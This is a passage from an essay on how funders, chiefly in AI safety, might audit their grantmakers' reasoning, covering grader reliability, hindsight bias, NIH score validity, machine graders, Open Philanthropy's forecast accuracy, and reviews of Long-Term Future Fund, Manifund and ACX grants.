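If each of 60 files goes to just one grader, it is

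10 ÷ (10 + 27/60 + 63/60) = 0.87

Both plans take 60 readings, or about 25 hours of work, per grantmaker. Reading more files once is better than reading fewer files three times, as long as the funder shares each grantmaker's files among several graders. A small funder with only 20 files has to use more graders. The grade for any single grant would still be unreliable under the second plan, so the funder should not publish it or use it to punish anyone.

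### What hiding the result can fix

In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Telling graders to ignore a grant's result is therefore unlikely to rid them of hindsight bias, which is another reason to have them grade the file before they learn the result.

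Hiding the result won't make graders agree, however. The reviewers of research proposals judged plans without knowing any results, and they still disagreed. Revealing the result could make graders agree more. In the example above, 37 of the 100 units of variance in individual grades come from real differences between files, so the ICC is 0.37. If all the graders learn which projects failed and mark them down, that might add 20 units of shared variance. The ICC would rise to 57 ÷ 120, or 0.48, even though the grades would be less fair. A funder that checked only for agreement would conclude that showing graders the results had improved their grading.

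Blinding is also difficult when a grader can recognise the project. Forscher and colleagues replaced the applicants' names with invented ones and excluded reviewers who realised the names were fictitious. In AI safety, a specialist may recognise a research plan by its method, and removing the method would leave little to grade. A reviewer from a neighbouring field is less likely to know how the project turned out but may also miss a technical mistake.

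Graders also can't stay blind to the result throughout a process audit, because somebody has to find out whether the stated reasons held up. The funder can ask them to grade the reasoning first, then record any change in the grade after they learn more. It can also measure the bias from knowing the result by showing the final report to a randomly chosen half of the graders before they grade. Comparing the two halves separately for successes and failures would show whether knowing the result raises grades for successes or lowers them for failures, a question the Hong Kong replication left open.

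### Do highly rated proposals produce better research?

Graders could agree with each other and still judge proposals by the wrong things. The largest test of whether reviewers recognise promising work again uses data from NIH, whose panels give each application a percentile score, with lower scores for better proposals. In 2015, two economists compared these scores with the results of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008.

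"Big Names or Big Ideas" (Li and Agha, 2015) compared NIH grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, controlling for the applicants' previous publications, funding and institutions. A score about ten points worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations, so the reviewers seem to have noticed something that wasn't on the applicants' CVs. The link was stronger for the most successful work. Each point worse was associated with about 1.7% fewer papers in the most-cited 5%, but about 2.5% fewer in the most-cited 0.1%. This is encouraging for funders who want exceptional results, if citations are a fair measure of them.

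Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew a much less favourable conclusion from the same data. NIH now rarely funds proposals with scores worse than 20, so they looked only at the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

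Both findings can be right. In the group that Fang and colleagues studied, grants with scores ten points worse received 96 fewer citations on average. But an individual grant's citation count typically differed by about 600 from what its score predicted. A funder would need roughly 625 grants at each score to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 96. NIH makes enough grants to benefit from a small average advantage, but for a funder that makes 20 a year, variation between individual projects would hide the advantage.

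Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell excellent proposals from seriously flawed ones, and suggest that NIH might choose the best 20% and fund some of those by lottery. If process audits are also reliable only for large differences in quality, a funder could use grades to decide which grantmakers to stop trusting, but it should not give one a larger budget because she scored 82 and her colleague scored 79.

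There are reasons to distrust citations as a measure of success. Researchers now cite more papers than they did in 1980, which makes old and new grants hard to compare, though the economists' comparison of grants within the same year should correct for that. When NIH funds a proposal despite a poor score, it often does so later in the year and with a reduced budget, which might itself reduce the number of publications. And an AI safety result could be useful to one company without attracting many citations.

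A good grade can cause the success it seems to predict. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes research on early-career scientists in the Netherlands whose applications had nearly identical scores. Over the next eight years, those who had just won a grant received more than twice as much further funding as those who had just missed one. Part of the gap arose because the losers were less likely to apply again, and the researchers did not find that better work by the winners explained the gap. A funder that counts later grants as a sign of success, as Manifund did for Timaeus, may therefore be measuring the effects of its own decision.

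### Rating the proposal and rating the funder's reasons

The NIH scores are judgements of proposals. In a process audit, a reviewer instead grades the grantmaker's reasons for a decision, and the two ratings can differ. Suppose a grantmaker rejects a brilliant proposal because three referees who know the subject have found what looks like a fatal error. If the referees are wrong, the proposal deserves a high score, but the decision to reject it may still have been well reasoned. A grantmaker who funds a brilliant proposal because she likes the applicant deserves a low grade for her reasoning. Evidence about one kind of rating is therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

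Marcoci and colleagues had people grade the reasoning in intelligence reports, but they did not test whether the better-graded reports reached more accurate conclusions, which they say remains an open question. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) complain that intelligence agencies adopted their methods because respected insiders recommended them, without testing whether they worked. They think some of these methods may even make analysis worse. A rubric for grant files could easily be adopted the same way, with a few admired grantmakers writing down what they believe they do well and funders using it without testing it.

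The forecasting tournament described earlier gives some reason for optimism, since its results suggest that good reasoning improves forecasts, even if rewarding people for appearing to reason well does not.

A funder could test its own rubric by grading many old files and checking whether the better ones led to better results. Unreliable grades would make this harder, because random errors hide real relationships. If the results are measured perfectly, then

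observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the grades)

Suppose that the true correlation between good reasoning and good results is 0.3. With one grader per file and a reliability of 0.37, the funder would expect to observe a correlation of only 0.18, and would need about 236 grants for an 80% chance of detecting it. Three graders per file would raise the reliability to 0.61 and the observed correlation to 0.23, reducing the number of grants needed to about 141. Because grants with known results are scarce, more graders are worth paying for when the aim is to test the rubric. The funder would need many more grants if they were hits-based, since most of the results would be zero. It could get an answer sooner by comparing the grades with the Brier scores of the predictions in the same files.

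### Machine graders

A language model can read 200 files in an afternoon, so using several graders would cost almost nothing extra. Some funders have already tried using AI to review applications. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (October 2026) reported that CRANE, a British research network, had used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity funding round. After academics protested, CRANE promised to review all the applications again.

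The protests don't show that the AI chose badly. If CRANE compared its old and new decisions, even many differences would be hard to interpret, because human reviewers disagree so much. Suppose one reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.25. Even the scores of a grader who knew exactly how good each proposal was would have a correlation of only 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with that reviewer's. A funder should therefore compare a machine with the average of many reviewers, and first measure how closely those reviewers agree.

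A model can grade consistently more easily than a group of people can, but its consistency is less informative. Suppose that a model's grades have a variance of 100, of which 37 reflects the quality of the reasoning, 50 reflects a fixed bias toward something irrelevant, such as tidy headings, and 13 varies at random between runs. Two runs would have a correlation of 0.87. Yet even if the funder averaged 15 runs, quality would account for only 42% of the variation in the final grades, because every run has the same bias, which 15 separate graders might not all share.

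Reviewers can grade consistently and still be wrong. Forscher and colleagues found that NIH reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because publications and earlier grants are easy to count. They point out that such shortcuts are reliable but not necessarily valid.

The preference for tidy headings is especially worrying now that language models also help write applications. Trattner and LaRosa argue that reviewers can learn less from polished prose than they used to, and that panels may respond by relying more on preliminary data and established collaborations. This would favour researchers who have already had funding. A grantmaker can also use a language model to make a weak rationale look careful, by adding a paragraph on alternatives she never considered.

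A funder can test whether a grader, human or machine, is judging the reasoning or the writing style. It can rewrite a rationale in plainer language without changing the claims, then make another version that keeps the original style but removes the only evidence for the decisive claim. A good grader should lower the grade only for the second version. The funder should run these tests on its own grant files, because a model that grades student essays well may not notice that a grantmaker failed to consider whether someone else would fund the project.

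Machine forecasts may be more useful than machine grades, because a funder can check them against what happens. On the day of the decision, the funder could give a model the application and ask for probabilities on the same events the grantmaker has predicted. If the grantmaker's Brier score is no better than the model's after a few hundred predictions, her phone calls and knowledge of the field are not improving her forecasts, though they may still help her choose what to fund. The comparison works only if she makes her predictions before seeing the model's. The funder also has to save the model's predictions at the time, because a newer model's training data might include the results.

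## What checks of past AI safety grants have found

Few people have checked whether funders of past AI safety grants decided well, and most who did looked only at how the projects turned out. The largest test of anything a funder wrote down beforehand is Open Philanthropy's 2022 scoring of its own predictions. It covered all the organisation's causes, including vaccines and hen welfare, so it is only indirect evidence about AI safety.

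### Open Philanthropy's predictions

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's grant investigators had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. Prieto reports that they had scored 743 of these, 382 as true and 361 as false. They had marked another 115 "Not Assessed" and had not yet dealt with the remaining 487.

The scored predictions had an average Brier score of 0.217. Predicting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the investigators did only slightly better, and in a quarter of the organisation's focus areas they did no better. The predictions' resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Sorting the events into two equal piles, "likely" and "unlikely", would have given the same resolution if 69% of the first pile and 31% of the second had happened.

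The calibration error follows from the three-part formula for the Brier score. About half of the events happened, so the base-rate uncertainty was 0.250, and

0.217 = calibration error − 0.037 + 0.250

The calibration error was therefore about 0.004, so the stated probabilities typically differed from how often the events happened by about 6 percentage points. A donor could have taken most of these probabilities nearly at face value, but they would not have helped her much to predict which projects would reach their goals.

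The resolution may be low partly because the investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. They may also have chosen questions that nobody could have answered with much confidence, in which case the low resolution is weaker evidence of poor skill. Open Philanthropy notes that untrained forecasters in the first year of Tetlock's tournament scored 0.21, and that Metaculus community forecasts averaged 0.150. But both groups answered different questions from the investigators and could update their forecasts, while the investigators made each prediction only once.

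The most striking result is also one of the weakest, because it rests on just eight predictions. Investigators thought these events were more than 90% likely, but only slightly more than half of them happened. If five of the eight came true, a well-calibrated forecaster who said 90% each time would do at least that badly about 4% of the time. Prieto sorted the predictions into ten groups, so one odd group is not very surprising.

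The other groups show some evidence of milder overconfidence. For example, events with an average stated chance of 6% happened 12% of the time. After a reader suggested there might be a general bias, Open Philanthropy fitted a straight line to the ten groups. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.77 to 1.00. At 0.88, the middle of this range, events given a 90% chance would happen about 85% of the time. However, the fit weighted the group of eight predictions as heavily as groups of 40 or more. Open Philanthropy found only weak evidence of overconfidence when it combined the predictions into two large groups, above and below 50%.

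About half of the predictions by Open Philanthropy's investigators were due within two years, and only 13% looked four or more years ahead. The longer forecasts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This gives a funder of slow research limited reassurance, because the investigators chose their own questions and may have avoided long-range ones that looked hard. Longer forecasts score better than shorter ones on PredictionBook, a site where users also pick their own questions, but in Tetlock's tournament, where the organisers set the questions, accuracy fell as the time horizon grew.

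The investigators also usually scored their own predictions, and even slight leniency could have made a large difference. If they had marked one prediction in twenty as true when it was false, and had given each of those a 70% chance, an impartial scorer would have arrived at 0.237 instead of 0.217. The 487 overdue predictions add further uncertainty because they weren't a random sample. Many belonged to grants that were still active and might come up for renewal. An average score of 0.30 on the overdue predictions would have erased the investigators' advantage over saying 50% every time.

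Investigators drew their predictions from the hopes and worries in their write-ups, so this exercise tested some of the reasons behind the grants, but not whether those hopes were enough to justify the money.

Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still use forecasting internally, but it does not appear to have published accuracy figures since 2022. Most of the 1,448 predictions that were not yet due in March 2022 must have come due by now, so it could report on a much larger sample. GiveWell (2024), by contrast, publishes its forecasts on each grant's page. It has also posted some of its questions on Metaculus, with $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments. Outsiders can therefore score GiveWell's forecasts, and GiveWell can compare its forecasts with those made on Metaculus.

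### Twenty-three grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019 have had the most systematic outside review in AI safety. At least two years after the grants, Sempere searched the internet for what the grantees had produced and sorted 23 grants into five groups.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 |
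| As successful as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 (13%) | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 (13%) | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 (26%) | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

Of the 17 grants Sempere could judge, 11 (65%) did at least as well as expected. The six obscure grants had not necessarily failed, since some grantees' work was just hard to find. Across all 23 grants, the share would be 48% if those six had all failed and 74% if they had all succeeded. The obscure grants were also larger, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000 for the rest, so Sempere could say very little about 36% of the money.

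The word "expected" is also a problem because the fund's managers had rarely given probabilities, so Sempere had to judge for himself what they should have expected. A reviewer would probably label a failed project "not successful" even if it had a 10% chance of success, which made failure the expected result. Sempere put the fund's success rate at 30% to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but he added that it might also mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

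Sempere tested only results, including in his two published evaluations, of Robert Miles's videos and the Kocherga hub. He also observed that, in general, grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to perform significantly better. This bears on the fund's reasons because it supports the common practice of giving weight to an applicant's track record. But a fund that relied too much on track records would favour people who can afford to work for free first.

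He kept the other 21 verdicts private, mainly to spare the grantees, so outsiders can't check whether he classified those grants correctly. He recognised that publishing them might have helped the public understand the fund better, and he asked readers what they thought of the trade-off. He shared the full version with some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful.

The fund has since become much larger. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Nobody seems to have published a similar review of these grants. An outside reviewer would have no public reports on $1.41 million of them, because the 52 recipients asked the fund not to include them.

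One manager revisited his own reasoning in public. In early 2022, Linchuan Zhang recommended $200,000 for the three founders of Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. According to his notes from the time, his main reasons were that the grant would let three strong engineers work on projects to improve the world, and that they were building their site much faster than comparable teams. He said explicitly that he was not betting on prediction markets themselves.

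By June 2023, Zhang thought the team was still working quickly and doing as well as he had expected, or moderately better. His reasons had largely held up, but he had become more confused about the grant's value, partly because money was now scarcer and $200,000 could have done more elsewhere. He was assessing his own decision, and he gave no numbers. Still, readers can compare his reasons in 2022 with what he thought of them a year later, which they can't do for most of the fund's grants.

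### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022, the fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games, a small studio, to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. A critic who later looked for the game found nothing, and complained on an online forum that Miles had already explained the problem in two videos in 2017 and that many of the fund's grants had even less to show for them.

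The fund does not seem to have published a detailed rationale for the grant. The fund manager who had been its main evaluator explained it in the discussion, but only after the project had apparently failed. The evaluator still thought games were a promising way to explain safety ideas, and said that most early-stage projects like this one produce nothing. At market rates, the money would have paid for only a few months of a good engineer's time. The evaluator would probably not make the grant again, because the studio had produced so little and because funding was much scarcer than in mid-2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a source of money for the field.

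Neither reason shows whether the original decision was sound. The first is about how the grant turned out, and the second is that the fund's bar has since risen. If the evaluator had written in July 2022 that the studio had, say, a 40% chance of releasing the game within 18 months, a reviewer could now ask how the evaluator arrived at that estimate. The studio had released a city-building game in 2020, which was some evidence that it could finish another.

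Another participant in the discussion thought the fund should have been able to predict whether the studio would produce anything. Nobody can know whether a game will become popular, but a paid developer should usually deliver something. This person suspected that if many of the fund's digital projects had come to nothing, the fund was not vetting applicants carefully enough. A manager replied that, as far as he knew, the studio had put in the agreed hours. He added that the fund had not paid in stages, and that today it would probably tie payments to concrete criteria. Agreeing on those criteria could double the time needed to evaluate an application.

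The main reason for the grant, that games can get people interested in AI safety, remains untested. A sceptic pointed to a popular game in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It attracted over 450,000 players in its first 11 days, yet the sceptic knew of nobody who had gone into technical safety research because of it. The evaluator knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game, and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000. Both relied on the people they happened to know, and the evaluator suggested that a survey of people in the field could settle the matter. Adding a few questions to a survey would cost far less than making another game.

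The game accounts for less than 1% of what the fund paid out in those 16 months, and the critic picked it because it looked bad. It is therefore no better evidence of the fund's overall judgement than a single famous success would be. The same manager asked the critic for a list of the other disappointing grants so that he could compare them with the grantees' private progress reports.

He also agreed that the fund should publish more reviews of its past grants. He wrote that it had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results and was looking for a better approach. In 2023, its staff had said they were trying to work with outside groups to reduce bias and expected to publish evaluations eventually, including of grants for people to learn new skills. The fund does not appear to have published these evaluations, and the manager did not explain what was wrong with the commissioned reviews.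 An explanation could have helped other funders avoid the same mistake, for instance by keeping better files if the evaluators had too little information.

One participant proposed spending 2% of the fund's grant money on outside evaluation. For the 327 grants, that would have been about $243,000, or roughly $740 per grant. This might pay for a day's work on each, enough to read the file, contact the grantee and check a few claims, but not to assess a difficult piece of research. A funder could instead spend the same money on about a week's work on each of 50 randomly chosen grants.

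### Manifund's reviews of its regrants

Manifund's regrantors explain their decisions in public, which makes it easier for others to review those decisions. Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* discusses six regrants that he chose himself, three that he admired and three that he thought suited the programme less well.

Unlike Sempere, Richardson considered the case for each grant as well as its results. In 2023 and 2024, two regrantors gave $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. ChinaTalk had since roughly doubled its audience to 51,000 subscribers and reported early on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Richardson referred readers to a comment by Joel Becker, one of the regrantors, for evidence that the grant was a good idea at the time. Becker had explained that philanthropists and advertisers were nervous about anything to do with China, so ChinaTalk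 was short of money for reasons unrelated to its quality. A reviewer could check this by asking the funders who had turned ChinaTalk down.

Richardson also separated the decision from the result when he discussed a survey of AI safety research, which received $9,000 from two regrantors. The new edition received about half as many reader votes as the previous one, and the glossy version for policymakers never appeared. He would still have endorsed the grant if he had known this in advance. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less convinced that the grant was particularly good.

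His objections to the other three regrants had little to do with results, since some of the projects had barely started:

- Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, received $200,000 for a new test of AI systems. The proposal was confidential and gave very little information, and Richardson worried that the test might help companies build more powerful systems.
- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a publication run by the organisation he directs. Richardson thought a donor who wanted to support that organisation could do so directly.
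- SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, received $100,000, although Richardson was concerned that its inexperienced leaders were expanding too fast. The regrantor, Adam Gleave, shared this concern but continued to support the grant.

Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old and that his earlier regrant for a test called WMDP would have been a fairer example. That is a reasonable objection to a review of results, but Richardson was mostly asking whether the regranting programme was the right way to fund these projects, which a reviewer can judge before the projects have results.

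Manifund's editor noticed that these regrants tended to be large, to come from a single busy regrantor, and to go to established organisations that already had plenty of money. He suggested that regrantors keep this pattern in mind, but warned that such grants can still be right. Manifund's later list of successes, in *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, gives his warning some support because it includes two grants that fit at least part of the pattern. One is the $190,000 that Hendrycks gave to WMDP, now a standard test of whether developers can make a model forget dangerous knowledge. The other is $335,000 for Apollo Research, which had already raised $2 million from larger funders.

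The 2026 list judges projects by their results, mostly their growth, their later funding and who uses their work. Besides Timaeus, it describes Becker's $7,200 regrant to Rob Long, a researcher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Becker thought Long was a leading expert with good connections at AI companies but was too hesitant about asking them for access to their models. Long later founded Eleos AI, whose evaluation of Claude Opus 4 was the first welfare evaluation officially commissioned by an AI company. That evaluation supports Becker's stated reason much more directly than the $2 million Eleos has raised.

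The regrants on the list total about $741,000, or 14% of the programme's $5.2 million budget. Manifund's public dashboard covers the other regrants, so an outsider could take a random sample of them and check each regrantor's reasons, though nobody seems to have done this yet.

### Updates on the ACX Grants

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs a small grants programme for ambitious projects in any field. His *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers 73 grants from two rounds, which cost about $3 million in total. Most have nothing to do with AI safety. Alexander asked the grantees to describe their progress and added his comments. At least 17 sent no update, and he looked some of them up himself.

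Some of the updates show that it can be hard to tell whether a grant succeeded. One group Alexander funded campaigned for Seattle to adopt approval voting. The city council put a rival method on the ballot, apparently to block any reform, and voters narrowly chose the rival. Alexander wasn't sure whether to call the grant a success, since Seattle got a new voting system but not the one the group had campaigned for.

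A team building software to check the design of drug trials switched to AI safety research after GPT-4 came out. Alexander "(almost) always approves" of such a change, but wondered what the original project might have achieved. An AI safety funder that looked only at what grantees ended up doing would count this as a success. Someone checking the reasons for the grant would conclude that it led to useful safety work by accident, and would see no reason to fund more drug-trial software in the hope of getting AI safety researchers.

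The most successful grants related to AI safety went to Good Ancestors, an Australian lobbying group that gave evidence to the country's Senate. Alexander credits it with helping get the government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, and estimates that it raised Australia's attention to the risks from the 50th percentile of possible outcomes to the 60th. He admits that lobbyists may be better than scientists at making their work sound successful.

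Alexander also tried to estimate the value of the whole programme. Startups that began with his grants were worth about $50 million, and an early investor might have owned 5% of them, or $2.5 million. Only a fifth of the grants went to such startups, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they were worth the equivalent of another $10 million. He treats the estimate as a sanity check because much of the startup value came from one company. The estimate also shares a weakness with Manifund's argument about Timaeus, because a startup's price doesn't measure how much good it does.

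He came closest to testing his reasoning when he looked back at his doubts. In almost every case where he had liked an idea but couldn't see how it would pay off, he now thought the doubt was correct and he should have taken it more seriously. For example, he thought he should have foreseen the problems of one group that developed an open-source vaccine. These admissions are valuable, but he seems to have relied on his memory, which hindsight bias may have distorted.

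He would also have to count how often projects disappointed him when he had no such doubts. Suppose he had doubts about 20 of the grants and 18 of them (90%) stalled. If 40 of the other 53 (75%) also stalled, his doubts were only a weak warning. If only 15 of the others (28%) stalled, he should probably have turned the doubtful ones down.

### What funders write down now

A future reviewer can check only what funders record today. The table shows what several of them keep.

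| Funder | Record made when deciding | What a reviewer could test later |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Internal write-up with the case for the grant and doubts about it, sometimes with predictions | Factual claims and predictions |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Written assessment and scores from −5 to +5 | Claims in the assessment, and whether grants with higher scores did better |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evaluators' valuations of the applications | Whose valuations best matched later results |
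| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators' valuations, which donors can choose to follow | Whose valuations best matched later results |
| Manifund | Regrantors' public explanations and the amount each gave | The stated reasons |

At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, some of whose team funded Miles through the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigates each application. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, that manager writes an assessment and scores the application. The other managers can then read the assessment and add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. Because the others read the first manager's opinion before scoring, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their scores would be more informative if they scored the application before reading the assessment and revised their scores afterwards, and if the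 fund kept both numbers.

The fund should keep each manager's score as well as the average. Three scores of 3 have the same average as two 5s and a −1, but in the second case one manager thought the grant was a mistake. If that manager often turns out to be right, the fund needs to know. The description of the process doesn't mention recording predictions or reviewing grants later.

Old scores can be useful even without a full audit. When money became scarce at the end of 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding threshold. It could calculate from its saved scores that the new threshold would have ruled out 28% of its grants from earlier that year. The fund could now check whether those grants did worse than the rest. If they did just as well, the scores are not much help near the threshold.

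The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons use valuations that show how much an evaluator wanted to fund one project compared with another. Later events can't prove a valuation true or false, and two evaluators may give a project the same value for different reasons. One might admire the founder but doubt the plan, while the other likes the plan but has never heard of the founder. If the project fails because the founder leaves, the valuations alone won't show which evaluator judged it better. Each evaluator could solve this by writing one sentence about what mattered most, even with only nine minutes per application.

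Manifund asks regrantors to write an explanation for each grant. These explanations can be informal, but they often contain what a reviewer needs. Marius Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons. In a comment on Lightcone's Manifund page, he says he had meant to fund individual researchers studying whether AI systems scheme against their users, rather than this kind of project. A reviewer could ask whether he later ran out of money for such researchers. Another regrantor, Thomas Larsen, gave $10,000 and noted a conflict of interest.

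Some Manifund regrants come with very little detail, such as the confidential grant to Epoch AI. Manifund claims that its regrants come with more detail than any other AI safety grantmaker's, which may still be true on average.

### Whether an audit has changed a decision

No AI safety funder appears to have said publicly that it made, refused or ended a particular grant because an audit had found a fault in its earlier reasoning. Funders may well have made such decisions privately. When a grantmaker turns down an application because a similar grant went badly, usually only a few colleagues know why.

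Some funders have publicly described learning from results. The Long-Term Future Fund manager who discussed the video game said he was no longer excited about speculative advocacy projects, partly because progress reports from such grants had rarely been encouraging. He added that this was a small sample, since the fund had not made many of them. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says that the first grant to Miles was partly to find out whether videos could be useful, and that its team has continued to fund him because the videos did well.

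Alexander now gives more weight to speed when judging applicants, because many of his most successful grantees had made progress quickly and answered messages fast. He noticed this pattern after seeing who had succeeded, so the next round of grants will be a better test of it. Manifund planned to give smaller budgets to more regrantors in 2025, which fits the editor's concern about large grants from a single person, but he didn't say that the review had led to the change.

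In each of these cases, the funder changed its general preferences rather than its decision on a named grant, and in most of them it was responding to results. Open Philanthropy's exercise could have led to changes based on reasoning. Prieto advised the typical investigator to be less bold with predictions that felt almost certain, and each investigator could see a chart of their own accuracy. But lowering a forecast from 95% to 85% would rarely change whether a grant qualifies for funding, and Open Philanthropy has not reported any case where it did.

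Funders could check with little effort whether their reviews affect later decisions. Each new rationale could include a line where the grantmaker names any past review that affected the decision and states what they would otherwise have done. After a year, the funder could count how many rationales had that line filled in.
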